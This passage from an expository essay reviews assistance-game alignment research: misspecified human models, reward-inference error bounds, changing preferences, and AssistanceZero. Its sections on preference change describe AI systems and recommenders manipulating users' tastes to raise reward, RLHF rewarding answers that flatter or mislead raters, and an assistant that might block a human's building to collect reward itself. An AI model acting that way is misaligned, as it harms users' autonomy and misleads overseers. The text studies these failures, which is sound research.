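Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measured the size of the error instead, and found one discouraging result and one encouraging one. The discouraging result is a theorem about tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any human model and any set of observed actions, there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the model, but for whom the machine's squared error is more than half the largest possible. They construct this human by changing the model so that only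 the observed actions become much more likely under the true reward. They consider such a person very unlikely to exist, because her bias would have to fall on exactly the actions the machine observed.

The good news is that the average error is at most proportional to the error in the human model, if behaviour responds smoothly enough to preferences. Formally,

E[(inferred θ − true θ)²] ≤ (2/c) × D,

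where D is the average difference between the person's behaviour and the model's prediction, measured by a standard statistic called the KL divergence. The constant c says how sharply the probability of each action peaks as θ varies. Roughly, the condition rules out an action that becomes less attractive as θ rises and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give a simple maze in which this happens, with "up" the best move for low and high values of θ but not for those in between.

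They then ran experiments in three small grid worlds, where a simulated person tried to reach a goal worth 3 without falling into lava, and could settle for a nearer stopping point worth 1. She either underestimated the 30 per cent chance of being pushed off course or cared too little about the future. The machine modelled her as noisily rational and had to infer what the goal was worth to her. Small errors in its model of her led to small errors in its estimate.

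Hong and colleagues found the same with real people. Ten volunteers played Lunar Lander, a game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the machine had to infer where the pad was. The volunteers misjudged gravity and tended to crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then gave the machine a series of models of the player, ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the better the machine located the pad.

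These experiments are more reassuring than the bound. For a person who discounts the future at the wrong rate, Hong and colleagues show that D is at most

2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × |γ − γ*| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ*)),

where γ is the discount factor in the model and γ* is hers. With the grid world's five actions, a largest reward of 3 and factors of 0.98 and 0.97, this comes to 500, so the squared error is at most 1,000/c. But the machine was choosing between values from 1 to 4, so its squared error could never be more than 9. The bound is informative only if c is greater than about 110.

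The experiments also simplified the machine's task. It had to find only one number, and every candidate described a person who wanted to reach the goal or land on the pad, so it never had to consider that the person might want to crash. Before the inference began, Hong and colleagues had therefore settled the hardest question that Armstrong and Mindermann raise. Hong and colleagues say that they set aside cases in which several rewards explain the data equally well.

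In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) restored those cases to the analysis and found that their earlier presumption was wrong. They measured the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0, when both rank all policies identically, to 1, when one reverses the other's ranking. If the machine's discount rate or its model of the effects of actions is wrong by any amount, the distance can be as much as 0.5.

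For example, someone who values a dollar next year at exactly 90 cents today neither gains nor loses by lending $900,000 now for $1,000,000 in a year. Someone who values it at 90.1 cents gains $1,000 from the same loan. A machine that assumes the lower figure can add any number of such loans, of any size, to its guess about what a person wants without changing what it expects her to do. But if her true figure is slightly higher, the added loans do change what she would want.

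The two results are compatible. Hong and colleagues assume that only one reward function fits the data, which excludes the enormous loans, and Skalse and Abate prove only that there is no guarantee without some such restriction. Skalse and Abate don't show that a sensible learner would often pick a bizarre reward function. They suggest narrowing the set of candidates, but add that it must still contain the true reward. The robot's prior raises the same difficulty, since it must exclude absurd possibilities without excluding the truth. The programme promises proofs, so it needs the guarantee, but the experiments offer only good results in small worlds.

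In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared the damage done by people's errors with the damage done by misunderstanding those errors. They simulated people with various biases in random decision problems and in a driving task. When the machine knew the type of bias, some biases made inference harder and others made it easier. When the machine treated everyone as noisily rational, the loss far exceeded any difference between the biases. For instance, a short-sighted person in a grid world walks to a reward at the bottom because she can't see the one at the top. A machine that takes her to be noisily rational infers that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one.

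A person's errors can help the machine learn how much she prefers one option to another. A perfect chooser takes the better of two options every time, whether it is better by a little or by a lot, so her choices show only which one she prefers. If a person errs more often when the options are close, the frequency of her errors shows how close they are. The machine can use this only if it knows that her errors work that way.

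### When Harriet doesn't signal

A human model can also be wrong about someone who makes no mistakes about her own interests. In the paperclips game, if Harriet values paperclips at 49 cents, she ends up about $4 worse off by making two staples than by making one of each as a signal.

The robot responds with 90 staples whether or not it expects Harriet to signal, but it draws different conclusions. If it expects her to act as if alone, it infers that a paperclip is worth less than 50 cents to her. If it expects a signal, it infers that a paperclip is worth less than 44.6 cents, because a signalling Harriet makes two staples only below that point, and so it rules out her true value.

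A small misunderstanding about how Harriet communicates can remove almost all of the robot's reason to let her correct it. Suppose the robot can check with Harriet before it makes the staples, and will make 50 of each if she objects. Under the condition derived from Neth's version of the hotel example, e < L / (L + G), the robot that expects no signal will defer to her if she gives the wrong answer less than once in 65 times, while the robot that expects a signal will defer only if she does so less than about once in 135,000 times.

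### Any known rule

The programme's main technical response came in 2018, when Malik and colleagues relaxed the assumption of perfect rationality. Their method needs only a rule, π_H(a | Q), which gives the probability that the human takes each action, given the values of all her options. While it plans, the robot knows how it would respond to each of her actions, so it can calculate those values and then allow for her errors. Noisy rationality is one such rule, and Malik and colleagues describe the class of possible rules as broad.

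They tested the method on a cooking game in which the human wants one of four recipes made from three ingredients. At each step the human and the robot can each add an ingredient or wait, and both score 1 if they make the right dish. In a version with two recipes, the human signals soup by adding tomatoes and a sandwich by waiting. A human who acts as if alone may add bread, which both recipes use.

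The table shows how often each kind of human got the dish she wanted when the robot had the right model of her and when it had the least successful of the three wrong models.

| Human's behaviour | Right model | Least successful wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Signals, no errors | 100% | 75% |
| Signals, noisy | 97% | 75% |
| Acts as if alone, no errors | 70% | 67% |
| Acts as if alone, noisy | 48% | 36% |

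Differences of a few points may be chance, because one of the wrong models for the human in the third row scored 74 per cent, and a wrong model shouldn't score higher than the right one.

The bottom row matters most for the objection because it describes a person who makes mistakes and isn't trying to teach. A correct account of her mistakes raises the success rate by 12 or 13 points, but she still gets the wrong dish, or none, more than half the time. This seems to conflict with the finding by Chan and colleagues that a wrong model does more harm than the errors themselves. The difference is probably because the cook's errors spoil the food as well as hiding what she wants, and no model can undo the spoiling.

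In a follow-up experiment, Malik and colleagues gave the simulated human a systematic bias towards waiting by adding 0.25 to her reward each time she waited. She therefore behaves exactly like someone who enjoys waiting, and only the experimenters' label makes it a bias. This illustrates Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that we can't tell from people's behaviour whether they are doing what they want or making a mistake.

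A pilot study by Malik and colleagues, which they called very preliminary, gives some evidence that real people signal. Twelve people cooked with two virtual robots, one designed to be taught and one designed to watch. The robot designed to be taught did only marginally better overall, but significantly better when there were five recipes to choose from, and 10 of the 12 people preferred it. The researchers had told them which robot was which, though many reported behaving the same way with both. Ten of the participants had technical backgrounds, and each dish took only two steps.

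Malik's method, as stated, also doesn't cover Russell's own example of the losing chess player, because the rule π_H(a | Q) depends only on the values of Harriet's options. Two chess positions can each have exactly one winning move, with all the others losing. In one position the winning move is an immediate checkmate, and in the other it begins a combination twelve moves long. If a win is worth the same however long it takes, Harriet's options have the same values in both positions, so the rule must give her the same chance of finding the winning move. A real amateur would nearly always find the checkmate and almost never find the combination.

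The mathematics could easily accommodate her, since the planner only needs a probability for each action in each situation. But someone would have to supply those probabilities for every situation and every set of preferences a person might have.

### Can the machine learn the mistakes?

Some researchers have tried to learn the human model from data. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues at Berkeley trained a neural network to imitate how people plan, using tasks whose rewards they already knew. They also tried to learn biases without known rewards, from demonstrations across similar tasks. According to Hong and colleagues, Shah's team concluded that this is difficult without prior knowledge, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument.

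In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) did without a model of human behaviour. They trained a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples of behaviour paired with the rewards behind it. They proved that, with enough data, no method can do better, even if the behaviour is very poor or consists of gestures. The method scored close to the maximum on the benchmark from Shah's work. On simulated robot-arm tasks, it inferred rewards about as accurately as the demonstrations allowed.

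The behaviour the method is used on must come from the same distribution as its training examples, and somebody must know the true rewards for those examples. Both requirements are easy to meet when an experimenter tells people to move an object to a marked spot. They are much harder to meet for a person choosing a career, because nobody can look up what she really wants and use it as a label. To use a network trained on robot-arm tasks here, we would have to assume that people's mistakes about careers resemble their mistakes with robot arms.

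*More Than Irrational* (2025) explains some apparently irrational behaviour as the result of imperfect memory and infers a person's memory limits from what she does. This is close to what Russell asked for, but the paper assumes that both the person and the machine know how the environment works, and it says its memory model is probably too simple for realistically sophisticated people.

Russell returned to the problem in May 2026 as a co-author of *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026), which calls the usual assumption that people act almost optimally "a big limitation". The paper studies someone who is still finding out what she likes, such as a new subscriber to a film service who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. It points out that earlier human models assume a person's behaviour follows a fixed pattern.

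What a machine can learn from such a person depends on how she learns. Suppose first that the machine is told only that her choices become as good, on average, as always choosing her favourite. A machine that predicts she will repeat her last choice will soon identify her favourite. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover how much she values the alternatives, however long the machine watches her. Two subscribers may both end up watching only thrillers, even though one likes comedies almost as much and the other can't stand them. The machine would need to distinguish between them when there are no thrillers to offer.

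If she is noisily rational instead, and her estimates of what she likes become accurate over time, the machine can recover all her values from how often she chooses each option. It does this by inverting the formula for noisy rationality, which requires it to know β. So the stronger guarantee again depends on knowing the form of her errors.

### Irrational in a known way

The programme has answered the objection that assistance games require perfectly rational people, and critics who still raise it are out of date. The off-switch paper's theorem about erring humans answered it for the simplest game, and Malik and colleagues answered it for larger ones.

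Replacing "rational" with "irrational in a known way" mostly restates the objection that the machine needs a correct account of people's errors. Malik's method takes the rule π_H as given, so for the claim that the robot's policy is optimal, the verdict is *accepted as a condition*. For learning what people want, the verdict is *accepted as an open problem*. Russell lists it among the open research problems in the 2022 essay and adds that machines will also need to understand how people break large goals into smaller ones, from writing an essay down to typing each word. In his 2024 talk, he still counted it as work to be done.

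The restatement is still progress. The assumption that people are perfectly rational is false, whereas a model of human error can be more or less accurate, and experiments by Hong and colleagues suggest that more accurate models lead to better inferences. Psychologists can also study errors in tasks where everyone agrees on the goal.

Chess is one of those tasks, so Russell's example is easier than the problem it illustrates. We know the loser blundered because we already know she wanted to win. When someone stays in a job she complains about, or keeps smoking after saying she wants to stop, people disagree about which part is the preference and which is the mistake. A better theory of cognition would narrow the possibilities, but someone would still have to decide which actions count as errors, and that decision would become part of the machine's model of humans.

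## What if the machine can change what people want?

Someone who keeps smoking after saying she wants to stop may be making a mistake, or she may have changed her mind. The basic assistance game can represent only the mistake, because θ, which stands for her preferences, stays fixed. People's preferences change with experience, and a machine that someone uses every day is a large part of her experience.

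In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell split the difficulty into a philosophical problem and a practical one. The philosophical one is how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change over time. The practical one is how to make sure that a machine has no incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. The answer to the first affects the second, because a machine gains by changing someone's preferences only if it gets credit for satisfying the new ones.

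### Opera and jazz

Suppose an assistant chooses Harriet's music for two evenings. She loves opera, but the assistant has few good recordings, so an evening of opera is worth 4 to her. An evening of jazz is worth 1. But one well-chosen evening of jazz will change her tastes, and from then on an evening of jazz will be worth 10 to her and an evening of opera 0.

| Plan | First evening | Second evening | Total by her taste at the time | Total by her original taste |
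|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opera, then opera | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| Jazz, then jazz | 1 | 10 | 11 | 2 |

A machine that scores each evening by Harriet's taste on that evening will play jazz, although this plan leaves her 6 worse off by her original taste. With more evenings ahead, the machine can spend much longer changing her taste and still come out ahead. If the change took a fortnight of evenings that were worth nothing to her, the machine would give up 14 × 4 = 56. It would then gain 6 an evening, so it would make up the loss after ten more evenings.

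A robot that plans inside the basic game won't do this. In its model, tastes never change, so it expects the second evening of jazz to be worth 1 as well, and it plays opera. But Harriet's taste can still change, and the robot will then misread her. If it plays jazz to find out whether she likes it, and this gives her the taste, it will conclude that she liked jazz all along. Or suppose it watches her choose opera on ten evenings and then, after her friends have won her over to jazz, choose jazz on ten. If its two hypotheses are that she strongly loves opera and that she loves jazz equally strongly, the evidence cancels out, and the robot ends up with the beliefs it started with, although Harriet now plainly wants jazz.

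The incentive also returns if developers train the machine by trial and error on people's reactions. Whatever the designers assume about θ in their equations, the machine has already influenced the people who give the later ratings, and training reinforces whatever raised those ratings.

The 2026 theorems by Ananthakrishnan and colleagues explicitly exclude the case where the assistant turns Harriet into a jazz lover, so the verdict for them is *accepted as a condition*.

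### From "a serious philosophical challenge" to "some progress"

Russell named the challenge in his 2019 book, and in the 2022 essay he asked whether the machine should help the Harriet of 2022, the Harriet of 2035, or some average of her over time. He found it hard to explain how anyone could rationally change her own preferences, since her future self would then be less likely to do what she now wants. Yet people's preferences have to change, because newborn babies have almost none of the preferences of adults. He suggested that children acquire preferences partly by something like inverse reinforcement learning, absorbing those that would explain the behaviour of the people around them.

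If he is right about children, a flat ban on influencing preferences would be a poor solution, because a machine that helps to teach a child will shape what the child wants, as any teacher does. Russell worried about a particular kind of influence, which he compared to the way culture and propaganda mould people to suit those in power.

Averaging over Harriet's tastes at different times doesn't remove the machine's incentive to change them. Under the jazz plan, she spends one evening with each taste. Two evenings of jazz are worth 2 by the old taste and 20 by the new one, for an average of 11. Under the opera plan, she has only one taste, and the total is 8. If the machine averages over the tastes that its own plan produces, it can still raise the average by producing tastes that are easy to satisfy.

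Designers could instead fix the weights in advance and count the jazz-loving Harriet whether or not she ever exists. Let w be the weight on the original taste. Opera then scores 8w, jazz scores 2w + 20(1 − w), and opera scores higher only if w is above 20/26, or about 77 per cent. In both the chapter and the essay, Russell refers readers to the philosopher Richard Pettigrew's book *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), which defends a weighted average of this general type. Pettigrew asks how a person should make a choice that will change what she values, such as whether to become a parent, and proposes that she combine the utilities of her past, present and future selves. But a machine can't learn the weights just by watching Harriet, because her choices show how much she values opera and jazz at the time, not how much each Harriet should count.

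In his 2024 talk, Russell called plasticity "one of the major philosophical problems" and said that researchers were making some progress towards understanding it. He didn't say what the progress was, but he had co-written two papers on the subject, one about the practical problem and one about the philosophical one. He wanted to avoid machines that satisfy people's preferences by manipulating them, and remarked that politicians already do this. His examples of red lines in the same talk didn't include manipulation.

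### Penalising the change

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, including Russell and Hadfield-Menell, studied the algorithms that choose what people see on social media and video sites in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). Such a recommender is a standard-model machine because its fixed objective is to maximise engagement. People engage more with what they currently like, so it has the same reason to change its users' preferences as the assistant has to change Harriet's.

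The researchers simulated users who choose from a list of items and whose preferences drift towards whatever they expect the system to offer. They made users with certain preferences more predictable, and therefore easier to engage. They then compared a short-sighted recommender, which considers only the next choice, with one that used reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over ten choices.

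They scored the results in three ways. The first score is ordinary engagement, which measures each item against the user's preferences at the time. The second uses the preferences the user started with. The third uses the preferences the user would have developed if the system had shown random items, which stands in for having no recommender.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random items |
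|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by pushing users' preferences into one small region. What it showed users had slightly negative value by their original preferences. The short-sighted recommender pushed preferences the same way, but less strongly.

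For the bottom row, Carroll and colleagues trained the long-term recommender on all three scores with equal weight, which penalises it for moving users away from the two benchmarks, so it's no surprise that it did better on them. Engagement fell by about 30 per cent. They describe this loss as slight, but a company that depends on advertising would probably disagree.

The penalty worked almost as well when the system had to learn from records of users' past choices how their preferences change. Its three scores then added up to 15.5, compared with 16.1 when it trained on the simulated users directly. The learned model understated the damage done by the recommender without a penalty, estimating that recommender's score by users' initial preferences at 1.28 when the true score was −0.08. But it still ranked the systems in the right order.

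These results all come from a simulation that the researchers designed so that a long-term system would act on its incentive to manipulate. Their method also needs a model of how preferences produce choices, though moderate errors in that model did little harm in their tests. The larger difficulty is the choice of benchmark. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that tries to keep people as they are, and acknowledge that their penalty will sometimes discourage harmless changes. In effect, they assumed an answer to the philosophical problem to make progress on the practical problem.

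### Eight answers and their failures

Two years later, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, examined the possible answers themselves. Russell was again a co-author. They work with a model called a dynamic reward Markov decision process, which consists of

- a set S of states of the world;
- a set Θ of states that the person's mind could be in, including her preferences, beliefs and moods;
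- a set A of actions for the machine;
- a transition rule T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), which gives the probability of the next state of the world and the next θ;
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ, which says how a person in that state of mind would value each step.

Unlike in the basic game, the transition rule here allows θ to change, including through the machine's actions. The model also has no hidden information, so the machine knows every θ the person might come to have and how to bring it about. Carroll and colleagues point out that this makes their conclusion stronger, because any difficulty that remains isn't the result of ignorance. The programme's main remedy, making the machine uncertain about what people want, therefore does nothing to remove that difficulty.

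They say that a machine influences someone if her preferences develop differently than they would have if the machine had done nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best by that objective influences her.

In their main example, a machine can show Bob conspiracy theories, which he now values at −100, or leave him alone, which he values at +10. If he sees the theories, he becomes a conspiracy theorist, who values them at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the machine scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, then over two steps leaving him alone scores 20 and converting him scores −100 + 100 = 0. Over three steps, the scores are 30 and 100, so a machine that plans at least three steps ahead will convert him.

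Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for cases with two possible states of mind and a change that can't be undone. If the machine can get more long-run reward per step after the change than without it, every optimal policy causes the change when the horizon is long enough. Shortening the machine's horizon doesn't reliably prevent harmful influence, because some of it increases reward immediately. For example, a recommender that looks one step ahead will serve clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can account for users losing trust in it.

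The paper compares eight ways of deciding whose preferences count. The table shows what the machine would do under each one to Bob, assuming he starts with no taste for conspiracies, and to Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek wants above all to be a poet, but he would hate being one.

| Notion of alignment | Preferences that score each step | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
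| Real-time | The person's at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final | The person's at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry |
| Initial | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the machine | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Myopic | The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
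| Privileged | One set that the designers declare correct | Depends on the set | Depends on the set |
| Constrained real-time | The person's at that step, but the machine must not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| ParetoUD | All that the person could come to have | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

Serving the preferences someone starts with and ignoring any change looks like the safest idea, but it fails in Derek's case. A machine that does this will push Derek into poetry and keep him there because he once wanted it, however miserable he becomes. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the same machine would have kept him one, even if he had begun to doubt. The natural-shifts notion fails in Derek's case in the same way. Since that notion resembles the random-items benchmark in the 2022 recommender paper, the group later found a fault in its own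 earlier remedy.

According to Carroll and colleagues, the final notion is close to how developers train chatbots with human feedback, because the raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that wins approval by flattering or misleading the rater therefore counts as good.

They conclude that all eight notions either lean towards unwanted influence or are too averse to risk, and their examples support this, though unevenly. Six of the notions lead to influence that the paper marks as undesirable in at least one of its five examples. The other two, the constrained and ParetoUD notions, never do. The complaint against them is that they often permit only inaction, which would be useless in a tutor or a therapist, whose job is to change people.

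ParetoUD, where UD stands for "unambiguous desirability", requires that

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ in Θ,

where EU_θ(π) is the expected total value of the machine's policy π to a person in state of mind θ. Among the policies that pass, the machine chooses one that can't be made better for some θ without being made worse for another. Bob's present self loses by every conspiracy theory the machine shows him, so the only policy that passes is to leave him alone.

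Of the eight, this comes closest to Russell's claim of non-negative value, and it requires that value to be non-negative for every person Bob might become. Designers can still get such a guarantee when preferences change, but in many cases only if the machine does nothing.

### Bob and Diana

Carroll and colleagues give a reason to doubt that any rule based on preferences alone could permit good influence and forbid bad influence. In their example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. After exercising, she feels energetic and values nudges at +100 and being left alone at −100.

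Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people would want the machine to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but any rule that uses only the states, actions and reward functions must treat them alike. Under constrained real-time and ParetoUD, the machine leaves both alone, which protects Bob but doesn't get Diana to exercise. Under the real-time notion, it gets Diana to the gym but also turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

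One answer is that the model leaves out what distinguishes the two cases. Conspiracy theories change Bob by giving him false beliefs, and exercise doesn't change Diana that way. Diana may also have a settled view about whether she wants to be nudged when she is tired. Carroll and colleagues agree that their argument depends partly on an incomplete description, and that their model can't directly express preferences about being influenced. But a fuller description would help only if someone decided which differences matter. The designers would have to say that deception is an illegitimate way to change someone, that encouragement is legitimate, and where encouragement becomes pressure.

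The same need arises when people change without a machine's influence. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that when people's moral judgements shift over time, a machine should take account of some changes and might do better to ignore others. Later judgements have a better claim to be followed if they reflect more careful thought about all the information. To tell the cases apart, the machine has to know what caused the change, which it can't learn from the judgements alone.

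In their workshop paper *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that designers govern how people's preferences develop. They want changes in people's values to be coherent, protected against manipulation, and such that people would endorse them on reflection. These criteria are reasonable, but each calls for the kind of judgement that the cases of Bob and Diana show to be missing from the mathematics.

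The programme has therefore *accepted as an open problem* each of the two problems that Russell separated. He accepted them in 2019, and technical work since then has made the difficulty more precise without removing it.

### Is there a utility function to learn?

Even the model with changing preferences gives Bob a complete reward function at each moment. Some critics deny that people have even that.

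Kanwal and Tran review decades of evidence that people often form their preferences while choosing. People like an option more after they have chosen it, especially if their initial preference was weak. They judge a medical treatment more favourably when a doctor describes the outcome in terms of survival rather than mortality, even though the probabilities are identical. If people form preferences this way, a robot that asks Harriet what she wants may be helping to create her answer. This is a problem for Russell's third principle, which treats human behaviour as the source of information about preferences and so assumes that people already have preferences for their behaviour to reveal.

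Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that preferences can have gaps. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option to the other, without finding them equally good.

The difference matters for the mathematics. If the two lives were worth exactly the same to her, an extra $100 a year abroad would settle the question in favour of moving. Suppose that it doesn't, although she would certainly take the better paid of two otherwise identical jobs abroad. A utility function u would then have to satisfy

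u(stay) = u(move), u(stay) = u(move + $100), and u(move + $100) > u(move),

which is impossible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments that found such gaps in real people, and they conclude that utility functions are at best approximate representations of human preferences.

*The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) turns this into an objection to assistance games in particular. A robot can be uncertain about which utility function Harriet has and still be certain that she has one. In the basic game, every θ comes with a complete reward function, so the robot gives zero probability to her having none, and no evidence can change that. This resembles the earlier cases in which the robot's prior excluded the truth. But Russell's advice to widen the prior doesn't help here, because no added reward function would describe someone who has none.

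Spizzirri grants that assistance games are a structural improvement on methods that learn a reward once and then optimise it, because the robot keeps accepting correction. A defender could add that the woman choosing between countries has a preference but hasn't worked it out yet. Russell's framework allows for humans who don't know their own preferences. Spizzirri relies on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so there is no correct weighting for her to discover. Watching more behaviour won't settle this old philosophical dispute, since someone who hasn't yet found her preference and someone who has none may behave the same way.

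Russell's public restatements all came before these two papers, so the fact that they don't address the objection proves nothing. But in an appendix to the 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, called it "questionable" whether a person has a "true reward function" at all. They argued that even if she did, nobody could discover it. Learning it from her biased and changing choices would require a correct account of all her biases. Asking her to judge without bias would require putting her into an ideal state of knowledge and calm that no real person can reach. They were thinking mainly about how to combine one person's different selves, and less about gaps at a single moment. With that limit, the verdict on this objection is also *accepted as an open problem*.

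### What a defender can say

The best reply starts from Russell's 2022 essay, where he defines preferences as preferences among "complete futures". A complete future includes what Harriet comes to want and how she comes to want it. She may object to a future in which her assistant secretly influences her to like jazz, even if she ends up happier in it. A robot that respects this preference has a reason not to influence her that way.

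Carroll and colleagues prove that any rule for scoring whole histories can be rewritten as an ordinary problem with a fixed reward if each state includes a record of everything that has happened so far. Changeable preferences therefore don't break the assistance game, because θ can stand for a fixed view about entire lives, changes of mind included. They add that the theorem doesn't determine which rule is right. Harriet's view about entire lives may change too, and the designers would then have to decide which of those views counts.

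Gaps in preferences have a similar technical answer. A robot could represent Harriet by a set of utility functions and treat her as preferring one option to another only if every function in the set ranks it higher. The ordinary case is a set with one member, so a robot that is unsure how many members the set has would be unsure whether she has a utility function, which Spizzirri says the framework can't express. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend representations of this general kind.

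Spizzirri anticipates this move and replies that the robot still has to act. When the functions disagree, it must weigh them, choose arbitrarily, or ask a human, and asking about every such decision would take too much of people's time. For an assistant, though, asking is often right. Someone deciding whether to emigrate doesn't want a machine to decide for her. The greater danger is that her decision will depend partly on how the machine presents the choice. Spizzirri describes users who consent because they trust the system, when the system has cultivated that trust because trusting users are easier to assist. The practical problem then returns whenever the robot has to rely on her answer.

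To remove the machine's reason to manipulate people, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that it should aim to meet the standards of a good assistant, as agreed by the people it affects, instead of maximising the satisfaction of anyone's preferences. A good doctor, for example, doesn't talk patients into wanting whatever treatment is easiest to provide, even if they would leave more satisfied. But the proposal would replace the first of Russell's principles, under which the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences. Somebody would also have to spell out the standards well enough for a capable machine to follow them, and Russell's loophole principle implies that this is hard.

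Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people already help friends, pupils and patients whose preferences are changing, and generally do so acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. Machines may be able to learn to do the same. This is a good reason to think useful assistants are possible, but it does not prove that people will be better off with them. A proof would need a definition of "better off" that still applies after the machine has changed the person.

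## Has an assistance game been solved at a useful scale?

Even if everyone agreed on what "better off" means and people's preferences never changed, somebody would still have to compute what the robot should do. For years researchers managed this only in toy games with about ten possible goals. In 2025 a Berkeley team that included Russell trained an assistant for a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals, and the assistant helped real people. But the team solved the game only approximately, and the programme's theorems describe exact solutions.

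### Why exact solutions are out of reach

An assistance game is a planning problem for a team whose members know different things. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out that general methods for such problems take doubly exponential time. Recasting the game as a problem for a single planner makes it much easier to solve, but they warned that the recast problem "may still be very challenging".

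At each step this planner chooses a move for the robot and a rule that gives the human's move for every possible θ. In the cooking game from Malik and colleagues, each player has four possible moves. With two recipes, there are 4² rules for the human and 4 moves for the robot, so the planner has 64 options. With ten recipes, it has 4¹⁰ × 4, or about 4.2 million.

Malik and colleagues removed these rules by having the planner calculate the human's response, so only the robot's four moves remain. But a plan also has to cover everything the human might do next. There are 4 plans that last one step, 1,024 that last two and about 4.4 trillion that last three. Planning algorithms discard most of these, but the number soon becomes too large for them to handle. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, treated the recast game as a theoretical tool and a basis for practical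 methods because it is hard to solve exactly.

According to *AssistanceZero*, researchers had "largely dismissed" assistance games for complex tasks because of this difficulty and because the robot needs an accurate model of the human. Some alignment researchers had another reason. An assistance game describes how a program should reason, but developers now build AI mostly by training large neural networks. Training checks only what a network does on the training examples, where many different programs would behave the same way. Developers therefore can't be sure that the resulting network is uncertain about people's goals in the way the theory requires.

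### Building a house with a helper

Cassidy Laidlaw and seven colleagues, including Russell, tested their method on a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build things out of blocks. Only the human sees the plan of a house, and the assistant learns about it only by watching. Here θ is the whole plan. Both can move around an 11 × 10 × 10 grid and place or break blocks. Both players gain a point for each block placed or broken correctly and lose one for each mistake.

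Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and got an assistant that did almost nothing. Early in training, the assistant cannot predict what the house looks like, so most of the blocks it places are wrong, and it learns mainly to stop building. Rewarding it only for its own moves helped slightly, but the team warns that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain reward by stopping the human from building so that it can place the blocks itself.

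Their own method, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the plan from acting on the guess. It extends AlphaZero, a program that taught itself Go and chess and chooses its moves by simulating how the game might continue. AlphaZero can do this because it knows the rules and the score. In an assistance game, both the score and the human's next move depend on the hidden plan, so AssistanceZero has to predict them. Its neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and produces four outputs:

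- how promising each of the assistant's possible moves looks;
- how many points the rest of the game is likely to bring;
- the probability of each type of block at each position in the plan;
- the probability of each move the human might make next.

To evaluate a move, the program simulates it, draws a reply from the predicted human moves, and estimates the points as

Σ R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) × p(θ | history),

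where the sum runs over the possible plans. For example, if the network gives probability p to an empty position being stone in the plan, placing stone there is worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points at once. Building there pays immediately only if p is above 50 per cent. The predictions also change as the simulated game goes on, so the program can discover that it pays to hold back until the human's next few moves show where the wall goes.

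The table shows the results on new houses, with a simulated human who imitates recorded players.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's building moves | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, basic version | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero did just as well when the team switched off the simulation after training and let the network choose moves directly, so its advantage doesn't come from extra computation during play.

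The team also trained two assistants in roughly the way developers train commercial ones. One predicts what the human would do next, like a program that autocompletes code, and the other also learned to imitate an expert helper. With a more realistic simulated human, they built 2.3 and 2.9 per cent of the house, while AssistanceZero built 26 per cent. But the imitator had only nine recorded sessions of the expert to learn from, far less data than developers use for a chatbot. The team also did not compare AssistanceZero with full RLHF, which is hard to apply when a rater would have to judge single moves such as a step to the left. The suggestion that assistance games could replace RLHF is therefore supported by argument but not yet by any experiment.

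### Which human to train with

AssistanceZero needs a simulated human to train with, and the team tried eight. Two learned to score as many points as possible, one by PPO, which approximates noisy rationality, and one by AlphaZero. Three learned to imitate five volunteers from recordings of 18 sessions in total. The other three combined imitation with planning.

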